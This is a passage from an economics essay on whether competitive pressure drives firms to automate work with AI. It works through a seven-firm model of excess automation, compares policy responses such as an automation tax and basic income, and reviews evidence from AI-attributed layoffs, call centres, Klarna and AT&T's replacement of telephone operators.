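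Korinek and Stiglitz, who make a leading case for steering technology to support wages, see it mainly as a policy for the period before machines can do most work more cheaply than people. As machines make labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more useful because more workers need help. Past a certain point, though, the losses from protecting wages outweigh the benefits, and a government does better to redistribute income directly.

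Some economists doubt that governments can tell which technologies to support. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson define "pro-worker" technologies as those that make human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026). Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, sees a contradiction in this definition, since skills are well paid partly because they are scarce. An AI tool that helped many more people teach well would expand their abilities, but it might also lower the pay of existing teachers. Mass literacy also lowered the pay of people who could already read, yet few people would say it was bad for workers.

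Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, argues that the effect of AI on jobs depends on the economy, not the technology. Suppose software halves the labour needed to draw up a contract. If cheaper contracts lead people to buy three times as many, law firms need 50% more workers. If people buy only 20% more, the firms need 40% fewer workers. The software is the same in both cases, so an official deciding in advance whether to approve it would have to predict demand.

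Gans would accept intervention if someone identified what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. The tax gap is a good candidate, and officials could remove it without judging individual technologies. Another is the cost of job losses to families and towns, which employers do not pay. Both justify changing the price of automation. This is easier than choosing which inventions to support, but it does less to create new work for people.

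In October 2026 Acemoglu posted questions about AI on Twitter. Gans replied to each and later collected the discussion in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Acemoglu was not convinced that competition between laboratories, or between the United States and China, would lead AI in a direction that benefits society, and he wanted democratic institutions to decide that direction. Gans accepted that developers impose their choices on everyone else, since a person always chooses the goal that a machine-learning system is trained to pursue. But he feared that limiting AI to a few safe uses, as Acemoglu had proposed, would leave experiments to a small group and slow discovery.

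Both reject the idea that the technology determines its own direction. This is a weaker objection to the argument from competition than to technological determinism, because a laboratory that builds tools for teachers may lose its investors to one that builds more profitable systems to replace teachers.

### Sunk costs and lobbying

A bad investment in AI can still speed up automation, because a data centre can be worth running even if it never repays its investors. Suppose the owner has to charge $3 an hour for a chip to repay investors, and $1 of that covers running costs. If the price falls to $2, the owner is still $1 an hour better off running the chip than switching it off. The owner will keep selling, and employers will get computing power a third cheaper.

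At $2 an hour, however, nobody would build another data centre, so the effect lasts only as long as the existing equipment. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years. Contracts can keep the spending going for longer. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, and may have to honour many of them even if demand weakens.

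Companies with so much at stake also have reason to spend money on politics. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. The industry is divided, though, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Political spending does not always succeed either, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. These campaigns are mostly about safety rules and who should make them. A serious proposal to restrict replacing workers would threaten revenue more directly and would probably unite more of the industry against it.

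### What railways and telecoms left behind

Investors have often overestimated how much they would earn from a new technology. In the 1840s they put so much money into British railways that construction spending reached about 7% of national output in 1847. By comparison, the four American technology companies' spending in 2026 equals a little over 2% of US output. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved. Yet the network nearly tripled in length between 1844 and 1850, and passengers used it long after the original shareholders had taken their losses.

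Telecoms companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Global Crossing, which had built a network linking several continents, went bankrupt in 2002, and a new investor bought a controlling stake for $250 million. The cables still worked, and cheap capacity later helped online video and cloud computing grow.

If AI investors suffered similar losses, employers might still end up with cheap AI. Trained models would survive, and the buildings and power connections would remain useful for decades. But most of the chips would need replacing within a few years, much sooner than railway lines or buried cable, and somebody would have to pay for the new ones. A crash would therefore leave employers able to automate whatever existing models could already do, but it could delay for years the better models and cheaper robots that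 full automation would require.

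## Why competing firms automate more than they would jointly choose

However cheap AI becomes, each employer still chooses which tasks to give it. A firm that considers only its own costs will automate a task when the machine, including the cost of switching, is cheaper than the worker. But if many firms do this, the workers they dismiss have less to spend, and all the firms lose sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose rule was used in the earlier two-firm example, modelled this demand externality. In their model, competing firms can automate so much that they reduce their own profits, though they do not necessarily automate everything.

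### The rule for a single firm

A firm has to compare what a machine and a worker cost for the same amount of work. If a machine costs $30 an hour but works half as fast as a person, it costs $60 to do what the person does in an hour, so the firm would keep a worker who costs $50 an hour. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) make the same adjustment in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, which models a whole economy where firms use whichever of labour and capital is cheaper after allowing for productivity.

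Using a machine for one task also costs a firm what it could have earned by using the machine for another. Gies College of Business (2026) points out that computing power is expensive and finite, so firms will use it for their most valuable problems and leave other tasks to people. Suppose a firm pays $30 for an hour of computing, cannot get any more, and could earn $80 by using that hour on another problem. Paying a worker $50 to do this task is then cheaper than giving up the $80, even if the AI would do the task better.

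The cost of making the change is harder to estimate. A firm may have to connect the AI to its records, rewrite its procedures, check the output for months and compensate the workers who leave. The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). This suggests many underestimated the cost.

### Seven firms with a hundred tasks each

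In the model, N identical firms serve the same market, and each has L tasks. Firm i chooses αᵢ, the fraction of its tasks to automate. Its profit depends on three amounts:

- s = w − c is the saving per task, where w is the wage and c is the cost of the machine.
- ℓ = λ(1 − η)w is the sales that the whole sector loses for each automated task. Workers recover a fraction η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and they spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products.
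- k is the friction, or how quickly integration costs rise. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so the next task costs kα to integrate once a fraction α is done.

If Π₀ is a firm's profit when nobody automates, and ᾱ is the average fraction automated across all the firms, then firm i earns

Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½kαᵢ²).

When firm i automates one more task, the average ᾱ rises by only 1/N as much as αᵢ. The firm therefore bears ℓ/N of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. It stops when the next task would gain it nothing:

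s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k.

If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole of ℓ and stop at α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k. Because α is the share of its tasks that a firm automates, results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The competitive formula does not include rivals' choices, so each firm would automate the same amount even if it could foresee those choices perfectly.

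Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, N = 7 and k = 1. To put this in dollars, suppose each of the seven firms has 100 tasks, and a task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if a machine does. Automating a task saves the firm $70 before integration costs and reduces the sector's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. Integration costs rise steadily from almost nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.

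When a firm automates a task, it and each of its six rivals lose $5 in sales. The firm counts only its own $5 loss, so it keeps automating until integration costs $65, at 65 tasks. If the firms chose jointly, they would count the full $35 loss and each stop at 35 tasks.

If all seven firms automate 35 tasks, each earns about $610 more than if nobody had automated. If they all automate 65, each earns only about $160 more. Workers' income also falls further, by nearly half at 65 tasks compared with about a quarter at 35. But the firms cannot simply agree to stay at 35, because a firm that went on to 65 while the others held back would gain $450, and each of its rivals would lose $150. When all seven go to 65, each gains $450 from its own extra automation and loses $900 from the others'.

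More competition makes this worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales it destroys:

| Number of firms | Lost sales a firm bears per task | Tasks each firm automates | Each firm's gain over no automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35 | $610 |
| 2 | $17.50 | about 53 | $460 |
| 7 | $5 | 65 | $160 |
| 100 | $0.35 | about 70 | $10 |

A monopolist has no rivals to harm, so it chooses the level of automation that maximises the sector's profits. Most of the excess automation appears with only a few competitors, and seven firms automate almost as much as a hundred. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into decisions that make sense for each firm but undermine the economy they all depend on.

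### When competition leads to full automation

Excess automation is a much weaker result than full automation. The firms automate every task only if s ≥ k + ℓ/N, so the saving must cover both the cost of integrating the hardest task and the firm's own share of the lost sales. In the example, the saving would have to be at least $105, which is more than the entire wage, so people would still do 5 of the 100 tasks even if the machines were free.

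The outcome therefore depends heavily on the hardest task. If integrating it cost $65 or less, the seven competing firms would automate everything. If it cost $35 or less, they would also choose full automation jointly, so competition turns partial automation into full automation only between $35 and $65. Below $35 there is no excess automation, but in a revised version of their paper Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating this as harmless, because the firms still replace every worker in the sector. The model also describes a single sector with a fixed list of tasks. For a whole economy, the condition for full automation would have to hold in every sector and for any new tasks people invent.

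Without friction, a firm automates everything if the saving s is larger than ℓ/N, its share of the lost sales, and nothing if s is smaller. If s is larger than ℓ/N but smaller than ℓ, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a machine costs $85 per task, so that automating saves only $15, and the sector still loses $35 in sales per automated task. With two firms, each would bear $17.50 of that loss, which is more than the saving, so neither would automate. With a third firm, each share would fall to about $11.70 and all three would automate everything. Each would then earn $2,000 less than if none had automated, but a firm that was the only one not to automate would lose about $2,330. A third firm that foresees this may decide not to enter the market.

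As in the earlier example of two firms, the dilemma ends once the saving exceeds the lost sales. If a machine costs $30, automating a task saves $70 and costs the sector only $35 in sales. Since ℓ cannot be larger than the wage, the saving always reaches ℓ as the cost of machines approaches zero. Firms would then have no interest in agreeing to automate less, so any restraint would have to come from workers, voters or governments.

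Better AI can also push firms towards full automation by letting those that automate take customers from their rivals. This happens when a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, whereas the example so far has assumed that they produce the same amount. Suppose that buyers other than the sector's own workers spend $100,000 on its products. If machines then produce 20% more per task than people, the seven firms automate about 89 tasks each instead of 65, and if machines produce 35% more, the firms automate everything. No firm gains market share, because they all do the same, but customers get more goods for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Because this pressure comes from rivalry for customers, it would remain even if every dismissed worker found a new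 job at the same pay.

Falling wages reduce the excess automation but don't eliminate it. If layoffs push the wage down from $100 to $80, the saving shrinks to $50 and the lost sales shrink to $28. Each firm then automates 46 tasks, although 22 each would be best for the firms jointly. The excess disappears only when the wage falls to about $32, close to the cost of the machine, and by then the remaining workers are very poor.

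If dismissed workers find better-paid work, competition leads to too little automation instead. Suppose they end up earning 20% more than before, so that η is 1.2. Each automated task then adds $10 to the sector's sales, and most of that benefit goes to rivals. Each firm therefore automates about 71 tasks, although 80 would be best for all the firms.

Employment has recovered from automation before. Fortune (2026) reports that farm machinery eliminated about a third of American employment in the early twentieth century and that the workers moved into factories, offices and hospitals. When spreadsheets spread, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers but gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that laid-off workers usually suffer large and lasting income losses. Both can be true, because the bookkeepers who lost their jobs were not necessarily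 the people who became analysts. But a firm's sales depend on total wages, including those of the new analysts, so counting only the losses of laid-off workers overstates the fall in demand.

### Which policies change the result

A tax on each automated task directly changes the comparison a firm makes. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who argued for charging people for the harm they impose on others. The correct rate is the amount of sales that rivals lose per task, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is $30 in the example. The tax cuts the firm's saving per task from $70 to $40, and the firm also loses $5 of its own sales, so it stops at 35 tasks.

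Other measures do less. The table applies each of them to the seven firms:

| Measure | Tasks each firm automates | Best joint choice for the firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35 | 35 |
| Basic income | 65 | 35 |
| Tax on profits | 65 | 35 |
| Workers receive all the profits | about 61 | 35 |
| Retraining that doubles recovered wages to 60% | about 67 | 50 |
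| Agreement among six of the seven firms | 40 in the six, 65 in the other | 35 |

A basic income does not reduce automation, because a firm gains the same amount from it however many tasks the firm automates. If the payments raise each firm's sales by $500, the firm receives that $500 whether it automates 35 tasks or 65, so the 65th task is still worth automating. A basic income could even increase automation by making the sector more profitable and attracting new firms. A tax on profits does not reduce automation either. If the government takes a fifth of every firm's profit, the most profitable number of tasks to automate stays the same.

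Retraining narrows the gap by making layoffs less harmful. In the example it slightly increases automation, because dismissed workers keep more of their spending power and the firms lose fewer sales. Payments that go only to people who have lost their jobs work the same way. Sharing profits with workers slows automation a little, but no firm would do it voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

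Each firm would have a reason to stay out of an agreement with the others. If six firms sign, they each earn about $480 more than if nobody had automated, while the seventh earns about $910 more. Joining would reduce its gain to $610. A firm that signed could also break the agreement secretly, because rivals cannot easily see how many of its tasks are automated.

An agreement within one industry would also achieve very little if its workers spend most of their money elsewhere. The assumption that they spend half their income on the sector's products makes sense only for a very broad sector, such as all mass-market goods. If they spent 2% of their income on those products, the seven firms would automate about 70 tasks each without an agreement and about 69 with one. Most of the lost sales would be in other industries, so an agreement would have to cover much of the economy to make much difference.

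The automation tax also has problems. Each of the seven firms would pay $1,050, much more than the $450 it gains from everyone's restraint. The firms would gain overall if the government returned the money to them in equal amounts. If the government gave the money to dismissed workers instead, only about half would return to the firms as sales, and the firms would earn less than with no tax. They would therefore have reason to oppose the version that helps workers most. Officials would also have to measure how much each firm has automated, and a tax in one country could drive automated production abroad. The United States currently taxes labour more heavily than machines, the opposite of the policy the model supports.

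Governments could give firms the same incentive by rewarding them for keeping workers. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for both a universal basic income and tax incentives to discourage layoffs. In the model, the tax incentives would slow automation, but the basic income would not. A payment of $30 for each task that a person still does would stop each firm at 35 automated tasks, just as the tax does, but it would cost the government $1,950 per firm instead of raising $1,050.

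Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, supports the automation tax but disagrees with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas about basic income. Their conclusion concerns only an unconditional payment funded from general revenue. If the automation tax funded the basic income, the tax would correct firms' incentives and the payments would support demand. Santens would also let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay. This could encourage automation, since paying the same wage for four-fifths of the hours raises the hourly cost of labour by 25%.

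All these comparisons apply while firms automate more than is good for their own profits. Once full automation maximises those profits, the tax has no excess automation left to correct. In that case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on profits to fund a basic income, because the remaining problem is lost wages.

### Whether the lost spending comes back

The weakest assumption in the model is that much of the workers' lost spending never returns to the firms. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) challenges this kind of reasoning, though it was responding to a viral scenario of an AI-driven economic crisis, published shortly before the model. Every dollar of output is income for somebody. If less of it goes to workers, more goes to owners, who spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as data centres. In the seven-firm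 example, the $30 that a firm pays for a machine leaves the sector permanently. In reality, some of that money pays the electricians who build data centres, and they spend their wages on goods and services.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond that rich owners spend a smaller part of any extra income than workers do, and spend much of that on luxuries. A supermarket chain that loses customers cannot quickly switch to selling luxury goods. This is a good reason to expect mass-market firms to lose sales, but it does not establish that total spending will fall.

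Total wages may also stay about the same. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, discusses an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists in which AI cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 45.2% by 2030 but makes the economy 32.4% larger than it would have been. If output without AI is 100, workers as a group would earn 60 without AI and 59.8 (45.2% of 132.4) with it, provided somebody buys the extra output.

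The harm is also smaller than "lost sales" suggests, because the firms in the basic model still sell everything they produce. When dismissed workers spend less, the price falls until other buyers take the goods. Part of the firms' loss is a gain for customers who still have their incomes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave this gain out when they compare profits and wages. Including it weakens their claim that the excess automation is pure waste, but does not change the firms' incentive to automate.

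The revised paper also addresses a more serious objection. If income shifts to owners who save more of it, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and spend the extra savings. Total spending then recovers, and the case for the tax disappears. The paper accepts this for an economy without frictions, but argues that the damage is real when interest rates are already too close to zero to fall far enough, or when dismissed workers cannot borrow to get through retraining. These conditions are not yet part of the model, which covers a single period and has no interest rate.

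Fornaro and Wolf's model includes interest rates. Workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists save part of their income. Suppose automation reduces the workers' share of income from 60% to 50%. If the central bank does nothing, spending falls, firms expect weaker sales and invest less, and output can shrink even though productivity has risen. If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, investment booms and output grows. Workers are better off once output has risen by more than 20%, because 50% of the new total is then more than 60% of the old one.

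The central bank may struggle to do this. At first, firms need fewer workers, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so the bank has to let prices rise instead. Later, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which would reduce firms' costs and support workers' incomes. They expect heavy investment to keep demand strong in the early years, and they do not predict a slump. Current spending on data centres fits that description, so the demand externality is probably weak for now.

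Restoring demand would not necessarily slow automation. Fornaro and Wolf assume that capital is always cheap enough for firms to automate every task that technology allows, so in their model firms automate as many tasks in a boom as in a slump. Economic policy still determines whether workers can find other jobs and what they earn.

If profits fell across an industry while its firms laid off many workers, that would be evidence that the demand externality matters, because technology that cuts costs usually raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks, but acknowledge that job losses have not yet been large enough for this test. They open their paper with the payments company Block, which cut nearly half its staff, but Sahm (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, objects that Block is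 not representative of American businesses. The test may also miss much of the excessive automation, because profits can rise despite it. In the seven-firm example, each firm automates 30 tasks too many and still earns slightly more than before.

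## What firms have done so far

If competition forces firms to automate, they should adopt AI soon after it becomes cheaper than their workers, and jobs should disappear first where AI does the work best. So far, firms have adopted AI quickly but replaced few workers with it. The clearest job losses are in call centres and among young people in a few occupations.

### How many firms use AI

The share of US businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 9% two years later, according to a large, regular Census Bureau survey. When the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, the share rose to about 17%. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

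These surveys weight all firms equally, so a small bakery counts as much as a bank with 50,000 employees. The share using AI was 55% among large EU firms. Some employees also use AI at firms that haven't adopted it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025.

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) found that among American businesses using AI, about a quarter had given it tasks that workers used to do. Only about one in twenty reported any change in headcount, and some of those had hired more people.

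### When unreliable AI is worth using

Tests of AI agents on freelance work suggest why a firm might use AI heavily and still need people. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 projects, half of which took a freelancer more than eleven hours. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $60. If the attempt fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer. The table applies these costs to the best agents' scores on the index from 2025 onwards.

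| AI success rate | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| No AI | $600 |
| 2.5% | $665 |
| 15.8% | $585 |
| 41.3% | $432 |

At these costs, trying AI first saves money once it succeeds more than about 13% of the time. A client can therefore have good reason to adopt AI while it still fails at most projects. At the highest score in the table, people would still do 59% of the projects. The index does not measure how many clients work this way. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations on the online market got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less.

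### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

In the first nine months of 2026, American employers attributed more job cuts to AI than to any other cause. AI accounted for about 21% of the 573,195 announced cuts counted by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, according to 李 (2026) in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*. By the end of November, the number of cuts attributed to AI was 160% higher than a year earlier, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was still less than one in a thousand American jobs.

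Employers also announced 41% fewer job cuts of all kinds through August than in the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Much of that fall reflects the end of mass dismissals by the federal government. Excluding federal cuts, the total fell 15%.

The number of job cuts blamed on AI varies too much from month to month to track what the technology can do. It was 38,579 in May (CME Group, 2026), 3,462 in August (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report August 2026*, 2026), about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large employers can dominate a month's total.

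Challenger's counting method adds to the problem. It records cuts planned over several years all at once. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group (2025) warns that announced cuts can include vacancies a firm has decided not to fill, and that some never happen. The reasons in Challenger's figures add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under only one reason. If a firm loses customers and then replaces some of its staff with software, only one of those reasons is counted.

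Even when a company truthfully cites AI as the reason for job cuts, AI may not have replaced the workers. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, quoted by CME Group (2026), said that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the jobs. Technology companies, which are under pressure to pay for data centres, have announced 26% of this year's cuts. If an employer lays off a programmer because it needs the salary to buy chips, investment in AI has caused the job loss, but AI has not taken over the programmer's tasks.

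Employers can also understate AI's effect on jobs. New York asks employers about automation on its layoff form, and none reported it in the first year. In China, where courts have ruled against dismissing workers because of AI, employers have good reason to give another explanation. A firm that stops hiring does not need to explain anything. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

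*November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that insurers and makers of consumer goods are now blaming AI for layoffs too, and that Challenger says they are tying AI to long-term plans for how they work. If those plans succeed, automation will have spread well beyond the industry that sells it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records show changes in employment without relying on the reasons firms give for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work. This does not mean that 16% of them lost their jobs. If both groups had started with 100 workers and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a relative decline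 of 16% would leave about 92 workers in the exposed group.

The decline in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than augment it. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. Pay changed little, so employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. They found the same pattern after leaving out technology companies and jobs that people can do remotely, so overhiring by technology companies is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, their method cannot remove the effect of a shock that hits only some of a firm's jobs. For example, from 2022 to 2025, American firms had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive even outside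 the technology industry. Many firms may have responded by hiring fewer beginners.

Other studies have found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI with official pay records. AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025) found no clear disruption to the overall mix of occupations in the United States in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

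These findings can all be true. Young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their employment barely changes a national average. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, while a firm that replaces beginners with AI may do so by not hiring them. All three studies also stop before the much stronger agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of how AI affected jobs in its first three years than of how it affects them now.

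### Separating automation from weak demand and overhiring

A firm with fewer employees may have automated their work, lost sales or corrected an earlier hiring spree. The three causes leave different traces:

| | Automation | Weak demand | Earlier overhiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's output | Holds up or grows | Falls | Holds up |
| Jobs that disappear | Those whose tasks AI can do | Many kinds | Those that grew most in the boom |
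| When sales recover | The firm does not refill the jobs | The firm rehires | Hiring resumes from a lower base |

Timing alone is poor evidence that AI has slowed job growth. 뉴스웨이 (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found jobs in the industries most exposed to AI had grown more slowly since the second half of 2022, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but central banks were also raising interest rates sharply around then, and many technology companies were ending their pandemic hiring boom.

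The American economy poses the same problem in late 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Firms face high energy costs, rising interest rates and the war with Iran, any of which could explain weak hiring. The causes can also combine, because a firm that has to cut costs in a slump may try software it had been putting off.

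The payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, shows how hard it is to tell whether AI is the reason for layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. But Block had grown from about 3,800 employees in 2019 to nearly 13,000 in 2023, and after the cuts it still had roughly 50% more than in 2019, which is consistent with overhiring. If its output grows over the next few years without much new hiring, that would support Dorsey's explanation. His prediction runs until February 2027, but the fall in announced layoffs does not suggest that most companies are following Block.

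### Call centres

Call centres are a good test of the argument from competition because the work is done on a phone or a screen, managers measure it closely, and clients can switch to a cheaper supplier. A call costs $2 to $10 when a person answers it and will cost pennies when an AI agent does, according to *Where will call center workers go*, a post on LessWrong.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide employment in call centres is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell from a year earlier in only the last eight of the 70 quarters since 2009, and the latest fall is the steepest. The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread.

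Weak demand is an unlikely explanation for all of this. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump would have hit both. The comparison doesn't rule out other changes specific to call centres, such as customers moving to apps and websites, but AI is a strong candidate.

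Employment has fallen by an average of about 2% a year, a small decline for work with such a large gap in cost. At that pace it would take more than thirty years to halve, but the decline has been accelerating, which suggests that it will happen sooner. TP, one of the largest operators, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts.

Call-centre employment in the Philippines, a centre of the industry, nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025 to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

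Employment can grow in one country while falling worldwide if work is moving there from more expensive countries. International exports rose by 17.5% after eBay introduced automatic translation of its listings, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI could similarly make it easier to trade labour between countries. For example, a company in Ohio may save more by hiring people in Manila who use AI than by relying on AI alone.

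Another explanation is that cheaper service creates more demand for it. Companies could answer calls faster or offer help at night. *Where will call center workers go*, by contrast, holds that the number of calls is fixed. This is probably truer of complaints and lost passwords, since few people ring their bank more often because its costs have fallen. If so, moving work abroad only postpones the losses. Human Resources Director's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back a contract with an offshore supplier after introducing AI. Hundreds of people lost their jobs, but the bank's own accounts showed no formal layoffs.

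Of the people who leave call centres in middle-income countries and find other work, only 10.8% move into better-paid jobs in fields such as technical support and software. Half move into sales, clerical work or a different customer service role, which Revelio Labs found usually paid less. Many of those jobs are also exposed to AI.

### Firms that brought people back

Some firms have replaced people with AI, or planned to, and then changed their minds. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of the service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank dropped a plan to replace 45 call-centre staff with a voice bot after call volumes rose instead of falling.

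Competition can therefore push firms back towards human workers, because customers who dislike dealing with a machine may switch to a rival that keeps people on the phone. But the reversals were partial. Klarna kept its AI assistant for routine questions and recruited people mainly so that customers could reach a person when they wanted one.

In one survey, 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, which suggests that such cuts are often mistakes, but their regret is evidence about the quality of AI at the time. A firm that rehired people because a chatbot gave bad answers in 2024 has little reason to keep them once a better chatbot gives good ones. Jobs are more secure where customers want a person even when the machine is just as good.

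### Replacing the telephone operators

Unlike these cases, the replacement of telephone operators is complete, so it can show how machines take over a whole occupation. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) studied it in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a history of call switching at AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network.

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator connected the two lines by hand. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, and the first exchange to use one opened in 1892. AT&T did not begin replacing its operators until 1919. By 1940 machines handled more than half of the network, and the company closed its last manual exchange in 1978, 89 years after Strowger's invention and nearly 60 after AT&T began replacing operators.

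Besides connecting calls, telephone operators found numbers for callers, recorded long-distance calls for billing and dealt with faults. AT&T had built its equipment, prices and procedures around operators, and Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that it had to redesign much of this before automation could work. Customers also needed telephones with dials and had to learn to use them.

Market size also affected when AT&T automated. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. In large cities, a call often had to pass through several operators, which made manual service expensive. A small town needed only a few operators, so an automatic exchange might never repay its cost. AT&T automated the larger markets first and the others as equipment became cheaper or the towns grew.

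The census counted more telephone operators in 1950 than in 1920, because Americans were making so many more calls. But in each city that switched to automatic exchanges, most of the jobs for young operators disappeared within a few years. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that later generations of young women were just as likely to have jobs, often as secretaries or in restaurants. It also found that the operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working at all ten years later.

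AT&T was close to a monopoly, but it still replaced nearly all its switchboard operators because machines eventually cost less. A firm can want lower costs even without a rival, so ending competition between firms would not by itself stop automation.

Competition might have made AT&T adopt automatic exchanges faster. Independent telephone companies, some of which competed with AT&T for subscribers in the same city, installed them years before AT&T did. But automating was easier for many of the independents, because they were building new networks and had no switchboards to scrap. AT&T also had less to gain from automating, because regulators set its prices partly according to its costs and could pass savings on wages to its customers.

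In the model of excess automation, a monopolist holds back from automating because it bears the full loss of sales that its layoffs cause. That cannot explain AT&T's delay in automating, since operators spent very little of their wages on telephone calls. The obstacles were the cost of the equipment and the difficulty of fitting it into the company, and a competitive firm would have faced both.

An AI agent can spread much faster than a telephone exchange, because nobody has to put up a building or install a dial in every home. But a bank that wants AI to handle complaints still has to connect it to old records, decide what it may refund and make somebody responsible for its mistakes. Better models can shorten that work, and some can already do part of it. If they come to do most of it, the sixty years at AT&T will be a poor guide to how long the next replacement takes.

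## Economic limits on automating everything

AT&T took nearly sixty years to automate a single occupation. An economy could automate almost every occupation and still fall short of full automation, because the last tasks might cost too much to automate or customers might want a person to do them.

### Weak links

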